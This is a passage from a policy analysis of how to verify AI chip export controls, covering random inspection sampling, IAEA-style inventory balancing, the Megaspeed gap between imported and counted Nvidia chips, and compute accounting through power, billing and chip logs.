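| Aarne and Grunewald, one million chips | 840 | 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months | $2.5 million | About $3,000 |

The CNAS programme looks expensive for one million chips because nearly all of its cost is fixed. It would employ three people in a central office and one in each of 30 US commercial offices around the world, at about $300,000 each, or $9.9 million a year. Cameras and scanners would add $120,000, and a stock of 100 replacement chips about $800,000. Each check would add only $200, mostly for postage and staff time. With 500 checks a year, the 33 employees would handle about 15 chips each. CNAS designed the programme for up to 30,000 checks a year, which by its own figures would bring the total to nearly $17 million.

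Shavit thinks one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners brought them to a central place, so five people could make the 4,600 checks needed for a stock of 10 million. CNAS's plan has 30 people because it wants an office near every owner, not because the workload requires them. A pilot in three countries could avoid much of the cost of these extra staff and offices.

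Unlike the CNAS programme, Aarne and Grunewald's would cost more as the number of chips grew, because auditors charge for each visit and more chips mean more visits. At a constant rate per chip, auditing 10 million chips would cost $25 million a year. The CNAS programme becomes cheaper at around 4.5 million chips. But its inspectors would still be looking for a loss of 10,000 chips among 10 million, whereas the auditors would visit nearly every large site at least twice a year. Importers would pay for the auditors, while the government would pay for the CNAS programme. The $2.5 million probably excludes BIS's own team of six to fourteen people to supervise the auditors, which would add $1.8 million to $4.2 million at CNAS's figure of $300,000 a person.

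Aarne and Grunewald call their cost estimate an upper bound, because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods. That may be optimistic. About $3,000 is plausible for a local auditor who spends a day or two at a site and writes a report, but not for two people who fly in from another country and run attestation tests. Even at five times the price, the audits would cost $12.50 per chip a year. The chips cost about $50,000 each, as implied by Aarne and Grunewald's estimate that $2.5 million is 0.005% of their purchase value, so cost is a poor reason not to inspect.

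### When the assumptions fail

The formula covers only the chips in the registry, because BIS can't pick a chip that nobody registered. The registry's entries also have to be accurate. At the failure rate found in Illinois, owners would replace about 0.2% of their chips in six months. If nobody updated the registry, 2,300 checks in a stock of 10 million would find about five chips missing because they had broken and been replaced. If 10,000 chips had also gone to China, the same checks would find about two more missing. BIS would then have about seven missing chips to explain, most of which had been replaced after breaking. A registry therefore needs an error rate well below the share of diverted chips that BIS hopes to detect.

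Selection also has to be unpredictable. The formula applies only if every chip has the same chance of being checked, and a smuggler who knows which chips are less likely to be checked will take those. Exempting small purchases reduces the chance to zero for the chips in them, and checking only recent shipments does the same for older chips. Owners can also influence the selection if an inspector accepts the excuse that a selected chip is away for repair and checks the one next to it instead.

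Inspections must also leave the owner too little time to bring a diverted chip back. The formula can account for this through q, the probability that a check on a diverted chip detects the diversion. If a smuggler could retrieve a chip from Shenzhen before the deadline nine times out of ten, q would fall from 1 to 0.1, and BIS would need 2,300 checks instead of 230.

Moving chips between an owner's sites is a danger mainly when inspectors only count chips. A company that should have 1,000 chips in each of two buildings, but has only 1,000 in total, could pass both counts by moving them between visits a week apart. Checking the chips' identities or visiting both buildings on the same day would expose this.

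### Choosing how large a loss to look for

N, the number of missing chips that inspections are meant to detect, is a policy decision, and it affects the number of checks more than anything else in the formula. CNAS chose 10,000 but wrote in the same paper that smuggling should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds of chips a year. Random inspection can't realistically verify that ideal, because BIS would need about 23,000 checks every six months to have a 90% chance of detecting a loss of 100 chips from a stock of one million, and ten times as many for a stock of 10 million.

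Random checks against a complete registry could have detected the smuggling that seems to have happened. According to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), a press release for Grunewald and Fist's later work, smugglers may have brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total by the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, or roughly 3% of the computing capacity of the world's AI chips. If 3% of the chips on a complete registry were missing, BIS would need only 76 random checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. These estimates are very uncertain, and a registry of chips exported from the United States would not match the world's stock. Still, the lack of a registry seems to have hindered detection much more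 than the number of inspectors did.

Epoch AI's 3% figure also implies that the world has about 22 million H100-equivalents, including those in the United States. The example with 10 million chips is therefore probably closer to today's situation than the one with 1 million.

Counting chips is a crude way to set N, because newer chips are more powerful. 10,000 H100s have the same total processing performance as about 4,400 B200s. A smuggler who took only B200s could supply a cluster of the same capacity with fewer than half as many chips, so BIS would need more than twice as many checks. BIS could correct for this by making a B200 about 2.3 times as likely to be picked as an H100, much as accountants give large invoices a higher chance of selection. The formula still works if S and N are both measured in H100-equivalents.

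Shavit also considers a training run to which several owners each contribute a small part of their chip stock, so an audit of any one owner would probably find nothing. Suppose 100 companies hold 10,000 chips each, and each contributes 20. Twelve random checks at one company would have only a 2% chance of finding a missing chip, while twelve at every company would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. Shavit's solution is to treat all the owners as one large owner, which requires many more checks overall. It also requires someone to review the results together, because a single missing chip at one company looks like a clerical error.

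### Weighting the sample by risk

CNAS's rate of one chip in 2,000 assumes that every chip is equally likely to go missing. The paper suggests checking trusted cloud companies less often and riskier buyers more often. Suppose that of one million chips, 800,000 belong to large American cloud companies and 200,000 to small firms that BIS knows little about. If BIS were certain that any diversion would come from the small firms, it could check only their chips. A loss of 10,000 would be 5% of those chips, so 45 checks would give a 90% chance of detecting it. But if the missing chips came from the cloud companies instead, these checks would have no chance of detecting the loss.

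As a compromise, BIS could keep the 230 checks and make 130 of them at the small firms. It would then have a 90% chance of detecting a loss of about 3,500 chips there. The remaining 100 checks would give it a 72% chance of detecting a loss of 10,000 chips from the cloud companies, compared with about 90% for a random sample. That seems a good trade if the cloud companies really are much safer. Some random checks on everyone are still worth keeping, since smugglers will try to look like the buyers BIS trusts.

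BIS would first need a consistent view of which buyers are risky. When the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General asked BIS's specialists how they chose shipments for checks related to Russia and Belarus, most did not mention using the agency's targeting guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. One specialist looked at transactions up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. None had done a risk assessment, and they kept no records of the analysis behind their choices.

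If BIS checks chips at small firms ten times as often as chips at large ones, a simple average over all its checks will overstate or understate the problem, depending on where the missing chips are. BIS can correct for this by weighting each result, so that one check at a large firm counts for ten times as many chips as one at a small firm. This requires BIS to have recorded each chip's chance of selection beforehand.

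Location checks could indicate risk much better than a buyer's size or reputation. Suppose that, of a million registered chips, 940,000 pass a timing check and 60,000 do not respond. If 10,000 chips have been diverted to China and all of them are in the group that did not respond, one in six chips in that group has been diverted. Inspecting 13 chips at random from that group would then give a 90% chance of detecting the diversion, compared with 230 inspections if the chips were drawn from the whole million.

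## Balancing declared holdings against the physical count

A random sample can reveal that chips are missing, but gives only a rough idea of how many. To get a number that the owner has to explain, inspectors need a full count and a ledger to compare it with. The calculation is the one accountants use for a warehouse's stock:

book inventory = opening stock + receipts − transfers − returns − scrapped chips

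unaccounted chips = book inventory − physical inventory

Suppose the Malaysian company that held 1,384 chips in early 2026 receives 320 more over the rest of the year, sells 144, returns 12 to the manufacturer and scraps 11. Its book inventory on 31 December is 1,537. If inspectors count 1,518, 19 chips are unaccounted for. A count above 1,537 would also need explaining, because it would mean the company had chips it never declared or had borrowed some.

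An owner can hide a diversion by understating receipts or overstating sales, returns or scrap. Either lowers the book inventory, so the missing chips don't show up as a shortfall in the physical count. The verifier should therefore get each figure from the other party to the transaction where possible: receipts from the seller, sales from the buyer, returns from the manufacturer and scrap from the recycler. The opening stock should be the previous physical count, if there was one, so that old mistakes don't carry over.

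### The nuclear model

The IAEA has long used this balance to account for uranium and plutonium. Its *Safeguards Glossary* defines "material unaccounted for" as the opening physical inventory plus increases, minus decreases, minus the closing physical inventory. Operators divide their sites into areas small enough that they can track everything that enters or leaves. They typically take stock once a year, and IAEA inspectors check the operators' figures, partly by measuring a sample themselves.

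How inspectors treat a gap between the declared amount and the physical count depends on the form of the material. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel to recover plutonium, and nobody can measure its liquids and powders exactly, so its books almost never balance. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% at such plants. At a plant handling 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, that is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Large gaps can also have innocent causes. By 1994, about 70 kilograms of plutonium had built up as residue inside the equipment of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan.

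Chips more closely resemble fuel assemblies, the bundles of fuel rods used in power reactors. Each assembly has a serial number, and inspectors can count assemblies without measuring anything. At sites that hold only such items, the IAEA expects the material unaccounted for to be zero and investigates any other result. Chips are also separate, numbered objects, so an owner can't blame a gap between the records and the count on imprecise instruments. A gap means that someone has miscounted, the records are wrong or late, or the chips are somewhere else.

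The nuclear system also relies on better records than BIS has. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a national authority reports each month's inventory changes within 30 days of the month's end. When material moves between sites, inspectors can compare the sender's figure with the receiver's. A chip registry could adopt both practices.

Chips are harder to track than fuel assemblies, though. An assembly usually spends years in one reactor and its storage pool, and after use it is too radioactive to move casually. A server can change hands several times a year, and its contents change whenever a technician replaces a chip. Honest owners' declared holdings will therefore often differ from the physical count, and a verifier needs some idea of how large the discrepancy can be without any wrongdoing.

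### Ordinary sources of discrepancy

At the replacement rate found in Illinois, 0.45% a year, a fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year. If the owner records both the removal of each failed chip and the arrival of its replacement, the balance is unaffected. But a book inventory built from import records would add the replacements without subtracting the failed chips, so after a year the owner would seem to have lost about 450 chips.

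At the 5% failure rate in the CNAS paper, the figure would be 5,000. The lower rate is better supported because it comes from observed replacements of recent chips. But it reflects only about five replacements a year among the 1,056 chips studied, and a bad batch or poor cooling could easily produce a higher rate elsewhere.

Timing can create a larger gap between the import records and the physical count than chip failures do. Suppose the fleet of 100,000 is growing by 50,000 chips a year, and each new chip takes three weeks to get from customs to a rack. About 2,900 chips will be in transit at any time. If the inspectors count the chips a month before the date of the import records, the records will include about 4,200 chips that had not arrived when the count was made.

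| Source of discrepancy | Assumption for a fleet of 100,000 | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements counted as extra imports | 0.45% a year, for one year | 450 |
| The same, at the CNAS rate | 5% a year, for one year | 5,000 |
| Goods between customs and the rack | 50,000 arrivals a year, three weeks each | 2,900 |
| Count made a month before the records end | 50,000 arrivals a year | 4,200 |

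The fleet could therefore show a gap of several thousand chips without any diversion. If the gap is due to timing, a chip that was in a customs shed in March should be in a rack by May, even if newer chips have replaced it in the shed. An inspector with serial numbers can check whether the same chips are missing on both dates.

There is no natural limit on how many chips an owner might have in storage. An owner whose building is behind schedule might leave 500 chips in boxes, or 50,000. But inspectors can count them, so they should accept storage as the explanation for a gap only after somebody has seen the boxes.

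Records can also use different units. A GB200 board carries two AI chips, so one record might list 1,000 boards and another 2,000 chips for the same shipment. A figure in H100-equivalents will differ from both.

These errors mostly make the gap look larger than it is, but missing import records make it look smaller. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips through Asian trade records. It counted only chips named in the documents it had, and believes its total is almost certainly too low. A customs entry for "computer equipment" may cover eight H200s, which would then also be missing from the book inventory.

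### The order in which to resolve a gap

It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, since each one leaves fewer discrepancies for the next. The first is to adjust the book inventory to the date of the count. Suppose inspectors counted the Malaysian company's 1,518 chips on 20 January, and the company had sold another 16 since its books closed on 31 December. The adjusted book inventory would be 1,521, and the gap would fall from 19 to three.

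Inspectors should match serial numbers even if the declared and counted totals differ by only three, because surplus chips can cancel out missing ones. Suppose 21 chips on the company's list are not in the building, and 18 chips in the building are not on the list. The totals would still differ by three, but 39 serial numbers would need explaining.

Next, the inspectors trace transfers and repairs. The manufacturer confirms that it replaced ten of the 21 missing chips, which leaves 11 missing, and that ten of the 18 unlisted chips are the replacements. The other eight unlisted chips belong to a neighbouring company. They may be there for an ordinary reason, but they made the gap look smaller, so the inspectors should ask why they were in the count.

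The company says eight of those chips are in a boxed server at a warehouse. Inspectors visit, open the box, test the chips and find the right serial numbers. Inspectors should make the company list all its storage sites before telling it which chips they are looking for. Otherwise it would have time to rent a warehouse and fill it.

The last three chips stay on the record as unexplained. The company may have thrown them away without recording it, or sold them. If three more go missing every month, the total will matter even though no single gap does. BIS should therefore keep old discrepancies open when it starts a new balance.

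### The Megaspeed gap

The most prominent gap between chips imported and chips found is at Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers. Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia showed imports of 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between the company's launch in 2023 and November 2025, according to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's 22 December 2025 investigation. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026).

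| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock in 2023 | Assumed to be zero |
| Receipts through November 2025 | At least 136,000 |
| Transfers, returns and scrapped chips | Not public |
| Book inventory, assuming none left | About 136,000 |
| Chips Nvidia found in late 2025 | About 86,000 |
| Unaccounted chips | About 50,000 |

The omission in the third row is serious, because every chip that Megaspeed lawfully sold or returned would reduce the gap. The 86,000 figure is also uncertain, because *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it differently, as Nvidia's count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. If that is right, both totals come from paperwork, and the difference between them is not a physical shortfall.

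The types of chip offer some support for this reading. According to the summary of Bloomberg's investigation, more than half of the imports were Blackwell chips, so fewer than 68,000 were older models. Yet Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. If all 86,000 chips had been there, about 80,000 would have been older models, more than Megaspeed had imported according to the customs records. Either those records omitted many older chips, or the 86,000 included chips that nobody had seen in a data centre. In the second case, more than 60,000 chips would have been missing from the data centres.

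The customs records run to the end of November 2025, but the public accounts give no exact date for Nvidia's count. By mid-November, Nvidia had already told Bloomberg that its visits had found the chips where they should be. Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that month, worth about $787 million. If these arrived after the count, excluding them from the comparison reduces the gap to about 32,500.

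These imports are odd because Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. A spokesman said the Commerce Department had since allowed Nvidia to send parts and replacement components. But 17,544 chips would be about 15% of the fleet Megaspeed had imported by then, or three years of replacements even at the CNAS rate. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China* reports that Megaspeed stopped buying in July 2025, so the chips may have been late deliveries of earlier orders. They may also have come from a reseller that Nvidia did not control.

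Replacement chips explain little of the remaining gap. If the customs records counted a full year's replacements as extra chips, that would account for about 500 of the 32,500 missing chips at the Illinois rate, or about 5,900 at the CNAS rate. Even the higher figure would leave roughly 26,500 missing, 13 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3.

Nobody has published a list of serial numbers for Megaspeed's chips, although the server builders should have one. Such a list could help identify Megaspeed's chips at other companies' sites. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. Those chips may not have come from Megaspeed, but if their serial numbers matched its purchases, that would be strong evidence that they did.

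The list of sites also needs checking. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, and two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. The servers could have been there under a customer's name or been moved before Bloomberg asked. Nvidia declined to comment.

Nvidia's main explanation is that the missing chips were in warehouses. In December 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had inspected the warehouses, that the hardware had not gone to China, and that it had identified "substantially" all the products. It declined to say how many chips the warehouses held. Grunewald reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, later said the company had "counted every one".

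The chips could be in storage. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to begin, and if it was stockpiling, it may well have bought more than it could install. At the power draw of H100 servers, 50,000 chips would need more than 60 megawatts before cooling, and Blackwells draw more. But at the average price of Megaspeed's imports, 50,000 chips cost about $1.7 billion, and most of the Blackwells had been in the region for over six months. Leaving them uninstalled would tie up that money while newer chips came out.

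Storage is the easiest innocent explanation to check. At 72 chips per rack, 50,000 chips would fill about 700 racks, which a small team could count in a few days. A published total for each warehouse would resolve most of the question if BIS had checked the serial numbers against the builders' records and a sample of the chips had undergone attestation tests. Nvidia has an interest in the answer, so its own statement can't replace these checks.

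The book inventory might also be too low. The new indictment in the Super Micro case alleges that Shao used his own companies to hide orders for Megaspeed. Chips bought that way might not appear under Megaspeed's name in customs records, and finding all 136,000 would not account for them.

### Denials and investigations

Megaspeed denies smuggling chips and says it complies with US export controls. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) reports that Bloomberg's investigation found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China but did find discrepancies between the imports and the data centres.

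The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, some time before the count, and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises in Singapore and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The statement includes no count of chips, and the Singapore visit could not have produced one because Megaspeed's data centres were mainly in Malaysia.

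Singapore's police have been investigating possible breaches of local law. They detained Huang for questioning and restricted her travel. By December 2025 they had released her, and she was assisting them. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) records that Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and that Singapore says it received "limited information or assistance". Such limits make it harder to reconcile holdings across borders, since the import records, the company's files and the chips may each be in a different country. Malaysia's trade ministry said in 2025 that it had no clear evidence of violations. As of 1 December 2026, US prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed.

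On 4 November 2026, the chairs of the House China, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a closed briefing, according to Public Trust Tracker. On 18 November, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, asked Nvidia and the Commerce Department for briefings. House Democrats wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the next day. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that they wanted to know how much influence Nvidia had had over the Megaspeed investigation. They set a deadline of 1 December for records, according to EconoTimes.

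According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that lawmakers want him to explain why his department took so long to blacklist Megaspeed. They could also ask him for Nvidia's inventory, with the date of each visit and the serial numbers found on it.

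Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. Some of the hardware may have moved by now because Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant. A count of what Megaspeed holds today can't show what it held in November 2025, so the auditors would need to start from the builders' sales records and trace each chip forward.

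## Comparing declared holdings with computing work, power and billing

A count made today can't show how many chips a company held last November, but its invoices and electricity bills from that month may help. A chip that has left the building does no work there, draws no power and earns no rent. Outsiders such as customers and the electricity company also hold copies of some of these records. The records can't distinguish chips in storage from chips that have been sent elsewhere, because neither are in use at the data centre. If Megaspeed's missing chips were in warehouses, as Nvidia says, its data centres' power bills would be the same as if the chips had gone to China.

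### What the amount of computing shows

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, introduced the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computing a customer has used. Avellar and Grunewald give the basic formula:

computation = peak rate × utilisation × active time × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that it delivers over the period. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

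Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 H100s ran for 30 days at 40% utilisation. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit rate, and 30 days is 2,592,000 seconds:

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 10,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations

If 2,000 of the chips had gone to China and the operator ran the other 8,000 at 50% utilisation, the total output would be the same as from all 10,000 at 40%. Both figures would be plausible for a training run, so an inspector couldn't tell from the output that a fifth of the chips were missing.

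The total does set a minimum number of chips. This much work would take 4,000 chips even at 100% utilisation, or about 6,700 if the verifier is sure that nobody gets above 60% on this kind of work. An operator with fewer chips must have invented some of the work. The number of declared chips also limits how much work is possible. 10,000 H100s can't do more than 2.56 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so an operator that claims more either has undeclared chips or has exaggerated the work.

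Auditors also need to use the right utilisation figure. The chip's management software reports the share of time the chip was doing anything at all, which is usually much higher than the figure the formula needs. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 93% while training a language model on eight H100s. Putting 93% into the formula would more than double the estimate for the 10,000 chips.

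### Records that narrow the range

Invoices can be checked without knowing utilisation, because cloud customers usually pay for the time they reserve a chip, however heavily they use it. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours and 8,000 provide 5.76 million. If customers paid for 6.5 million, the operator needed at least 9,000 chips, unless it rented some from another company. A dishonest operator can invent a customer, so the auditor should ask a few customers for their copies of the bills and check that the payments reached the operator's bank account. Invoices can't be used to check a company that uses all its chips itself.

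Logs from individual chips could be stronger evidence. If each chip recorded its active time and signed the record with the key it uses for attestation, the verifier could count how many different chips had signed. An operator with 8,000 chips could not produce signed logs from 10,000. The verifier would still have to check where each chip was when it signed. Ordinary chip readings have no such protection. They pass through software that the operator controls, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) warns that the operator could make up readings or replay old ones.

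Network switches can count the data each server exchanges with the others, and these counts can show which servers took part in a job. If an operator declares a training run on 1,250 servers but only 1,000 exchanged data, the other 250 need explaining. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud providers already collect such figures to keep their systems running.

An engineer can check the electricity meter by estimating how much heat the cooling water removes, using the water's flow rate and temperature rise. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the two figures should be close. If the meter shows 9 megawatts and the water carries away 7, one of the instruments is wrong or someone has tampered with it. An electric heater would raise both readings, so a match doesn't prove that chips used the power.

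### A worked power example

Housing 10,000 H100s takes 1,250 servers, and in practice each server draws less than Nvidia's stated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. Latif and colleagues measured one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and found that its typical draw depended heavily on the job.

| What the servers are doing | Draw per server | 1,250 servers | 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
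| Manufacturer's maximum | 10.2 kW | 12.8 MW | 10.2 MW |
| Stress test of all processors | 8.43 kW | 10.5 MW | 8.4 MW |
| Training a language model | 7.92 kW | 9.9 MW | 7.9 MW |
| Training an image classifier, large batches | 6.26 kW | 7.8 MW | 6.3 MW |
| Training an image classifier, small batches | 4.68 kW | 5.9 MW | 4.7 MW |
| Nothing | 1.86 kW | 2.3 MW | 1.9 MW |

Suppose a meter shows that the servers drew an average of 7.5 megawatts in total. Dividing by the manufacturer's maximum power per server gives 735 servers, or about 5,900 chips, which would wrongly suggest that an honest operator had lost two-fifths of its stock. Dividing by the measured draw for the three training jobs gives between 7,600 and 12,800 chips. That range is reasonable if the verifier doesn't know what the servers were doing, and it includes both 8,000 and 10,000.

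Power draw gives a better estimate of the number of chips when the job they are running is known. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts a server's power draw from how much computation it does. The model's average error was 11.4%, compared with 27% to 37% for estimates based on the manufacturer's maximum. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of predictions would be within 28% of the true figure. An estimate of 10,000 chips could then be wrong by about 2,800, so a fifth of the chips could be missing without anyone noticing. Adding more servers doesn't reduce the percentage error, because they are all running the same job and the model would be wrong about all of them in the same direction.

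Measuring the draw on site would be more accurate. An inspector could pick 20 servers at random and meter them while they run the declared job. If they average 7 kilowatts, 1,250 servers should draw 8.75 megawatts, and a total of 7 megawatts would mean that a fifth of them are missing or switched off. The operator would struggle to hide this by working the other 1,000 harder, because each would have to draw 8.75 kilowatts, more than Latif and colleagues measured even in a stress test. If the declared job were lighter, the remaining servers could make up the difference. The operator could also plug in 1.75 megawatts of heaters, which at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour would cost about $126,000 a month to run, little compared with the price of the 2,000 chips in the missing servers.

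The meter's position also matters, because the utility's meter counts cooling and other overhead as well as computing. Engineers describe this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. If the utility's meter reads 10.5 megawatts, the equipment draws 8.75 megawatts at a PUE of 1.2 but only 7.5 at a PUE of 1.4. Not knowing the PUE can therefore hide almost as large a loss as the one in the example. A meter on the cables that feed the server racks avoids this uncertainty.

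*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates the power needs of large clusters from the type and number of their chips. Its estimates have a correlation of 0.97 with the figures that owners reported, but a correlation can be that high even if every estimate is too large by the same factor. The estimates are also of peak demand, and average consumption is usually only a fraction of that.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that getting the utility's records requires the utility's cooperation, and that a 10-megawatt load does not by itself identify an AI data centre, because many other data centres and cryptocurrency mines draw as much. This ambiguity is a serious problem when searching for secret sites, but less so at a declared site, where an inspector can see what the building contains.

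Electricity is a poorer measure of how much work the chips did. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest estimating the number of operations by multiplying the chips' power draw by their energy efficiency, but warn that efficiency depends in complicated ways on temperature, cooling, wear and the power draw itself. The two image-classifier runs at Brookhaven performed the same task, but the one with small batches used 123 kilowatt-hours and the one with large batches used 30. A verifier who inferred the amount of training from the electricity could have been wrong by a factor of four.

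### Auditing what cloud providers sell

Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", which check how much computing a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. The provider gathers logs of which chips it assigned to whom, bills, and any readings of utilisation or power, and links them to a unique identifier for each customer. It then applies the formula, and if it has no utilisation readings, it can assume a standard figure or estimate one from power. It adds up each customer's jobs, compares them with the total chip-hours it billed, and reports to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

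To limit the burden, they would cover only customers who exceed some threshold of chip-hours per quarter in places with a high risk of prohibited use. They rate the method as medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive.

An auditor can balance chip-hours as well as chips. An operator with 1,000 H200s has about 4.38 million chip-hours in half a year. If invoices cover 3.5 million and maintenance and idle time another 300,000, then 580,000 are unexplained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could use such a balance to show that it has too few hours left for a prohibited training run. The 580,000 hours in this example are only about a fifth of what DeepSeek needed to train V3.

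But they would be enough to rent 800 chips to an undeclared Chinese customer for 30 days. That would put the operator above the threshold in November's rule on remote access, which limits capacity (12 million TPP) rather than the amount of work done. Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the rule came out and mainly had in mind a limit on total computation. A customer renting 800 H200s for one week would be above the threshold, while one renting 100 for eight weeks would not, even though both would use the same number of chip-hours. Since a half-yearly total would be the same for both, auditors would need the assignment logs to see the largest number of chips that each customer and its affiliates had at any one time.

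Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the necessary data already existed. They distinguished a theoretical estimate, based on which chips a customer has reserved and for how long, from an empirical estimate, based on hardware readings. The theoretical estimate needs only billing data, which they considered very difficult or impossible for customers to alter. The empirical estimate is harder to get when a customer rents a "bare-metal" server and controls all the software on it.

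Heim and colleagues mostly treat the customer as the possible cheat and the provider as the checker. In export control cases the provider may be the suspect, as with Megaspeed, and could falsify its own assignment logs. Heim and colleagues recognise this problem for AI companies that run their own data centres or have close ties to their provider, and suggest outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection. The same measures would be sensible for small providers in countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

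### Customers who use several providers

A Chinese company could rent 600 H200s from each of five unrelated providers. Each provider would supply about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but the company would have 3,000 chips in total. If the providers' data centres were not networked together, the rule's provision on linked data centres might not apply.

Researchers call splitting work to avoid regulation "structuring", a term from money laundering. Heim and colleagues thought structuring would be difficult for the largest training runs. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computing as the last, so if a threshold were set just above today's models, a developer would have to split the training of a next-generation model among more than ten large providers to stay below it. This argument is much weaker for the November rule, because many companies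 can supply 600 chips and a customer that wants to run finished models for its users can put a separate copy in each data centre.

Training across several sites is harder to arrange than training at one, but it leaves fewer traces than it used to. The sites that trained the INTELLECT-1 model over the internet exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Monitoring data volumes and internet addresses might still reveal that sites are connected, but that would be difficult unless providers shared information.

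Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, where they derive a detection method from what they consider realistic assumptions about cloud providers' capabilities. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) write in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the method would depend on each provider being able to tell what kind of work its own chips are doing.

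Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform on which providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. For the November rule, providers might need to share little more than each large customer's ultimate parent and the number of chips the customer rents. BIS could then add up the five rentals, although the total would omit chips rented from any provider that did not take part.

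### Matching chips' logs to declared training runs

In 2023, Shavit proposed snapshots that would connect an operator's account of its work to individual chips. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The operator would keep the copy, and the chip would keep only a hash, a short code computed from it. Any change to the copy would almost certainly produce a different hash. Because the operator couldn't predict when a snapshot would happen, it couldn't load a harmless model just beforehand.

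For each training run, the operator would also keep a transcript of the training data in order, the settings, and the versions of the model saved along the way. When inspectors picked a chip, they would check its serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The operator would have to produce a transcript that accounts for each hash. If a chip had logged weights that belong to no declared run, the inspectors would know that it had done undeclared work.

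A dishonest operator might write a false transcript. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would repeat a few short stretches between saved versions of the model and check whether the resulting weights nearly match the saved ones. The match can't be exact because of small variations in the hardware.

No secure version of this last check existed when Shavit wrote. The closest methods were designed to prove who had trained a model, and researchers had already found ways to fool some of them. An operator hiding a prohibited run also knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on forging one than it spent on the training. Shavit suggests making operators commit to their data and settings before a run starts, when they can't know which weights the chip will log. Committing to the data in advance is difficult when the model generates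 some of it during training.

Many chips already in use lack the security features the scheme needs, and ordinary scientific computing would need an exemption until someone found a reliable way to tell it from AI training. The scheme is also limited as an export control tool because a perfect match would establish which model a chip had trained, but not whether the customer was Malaysian or Chinese. The scheme would be most useful for exposing an operator that had falsely declared its chips idle or invented work for them.

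### Inferring the work from power and chip readings

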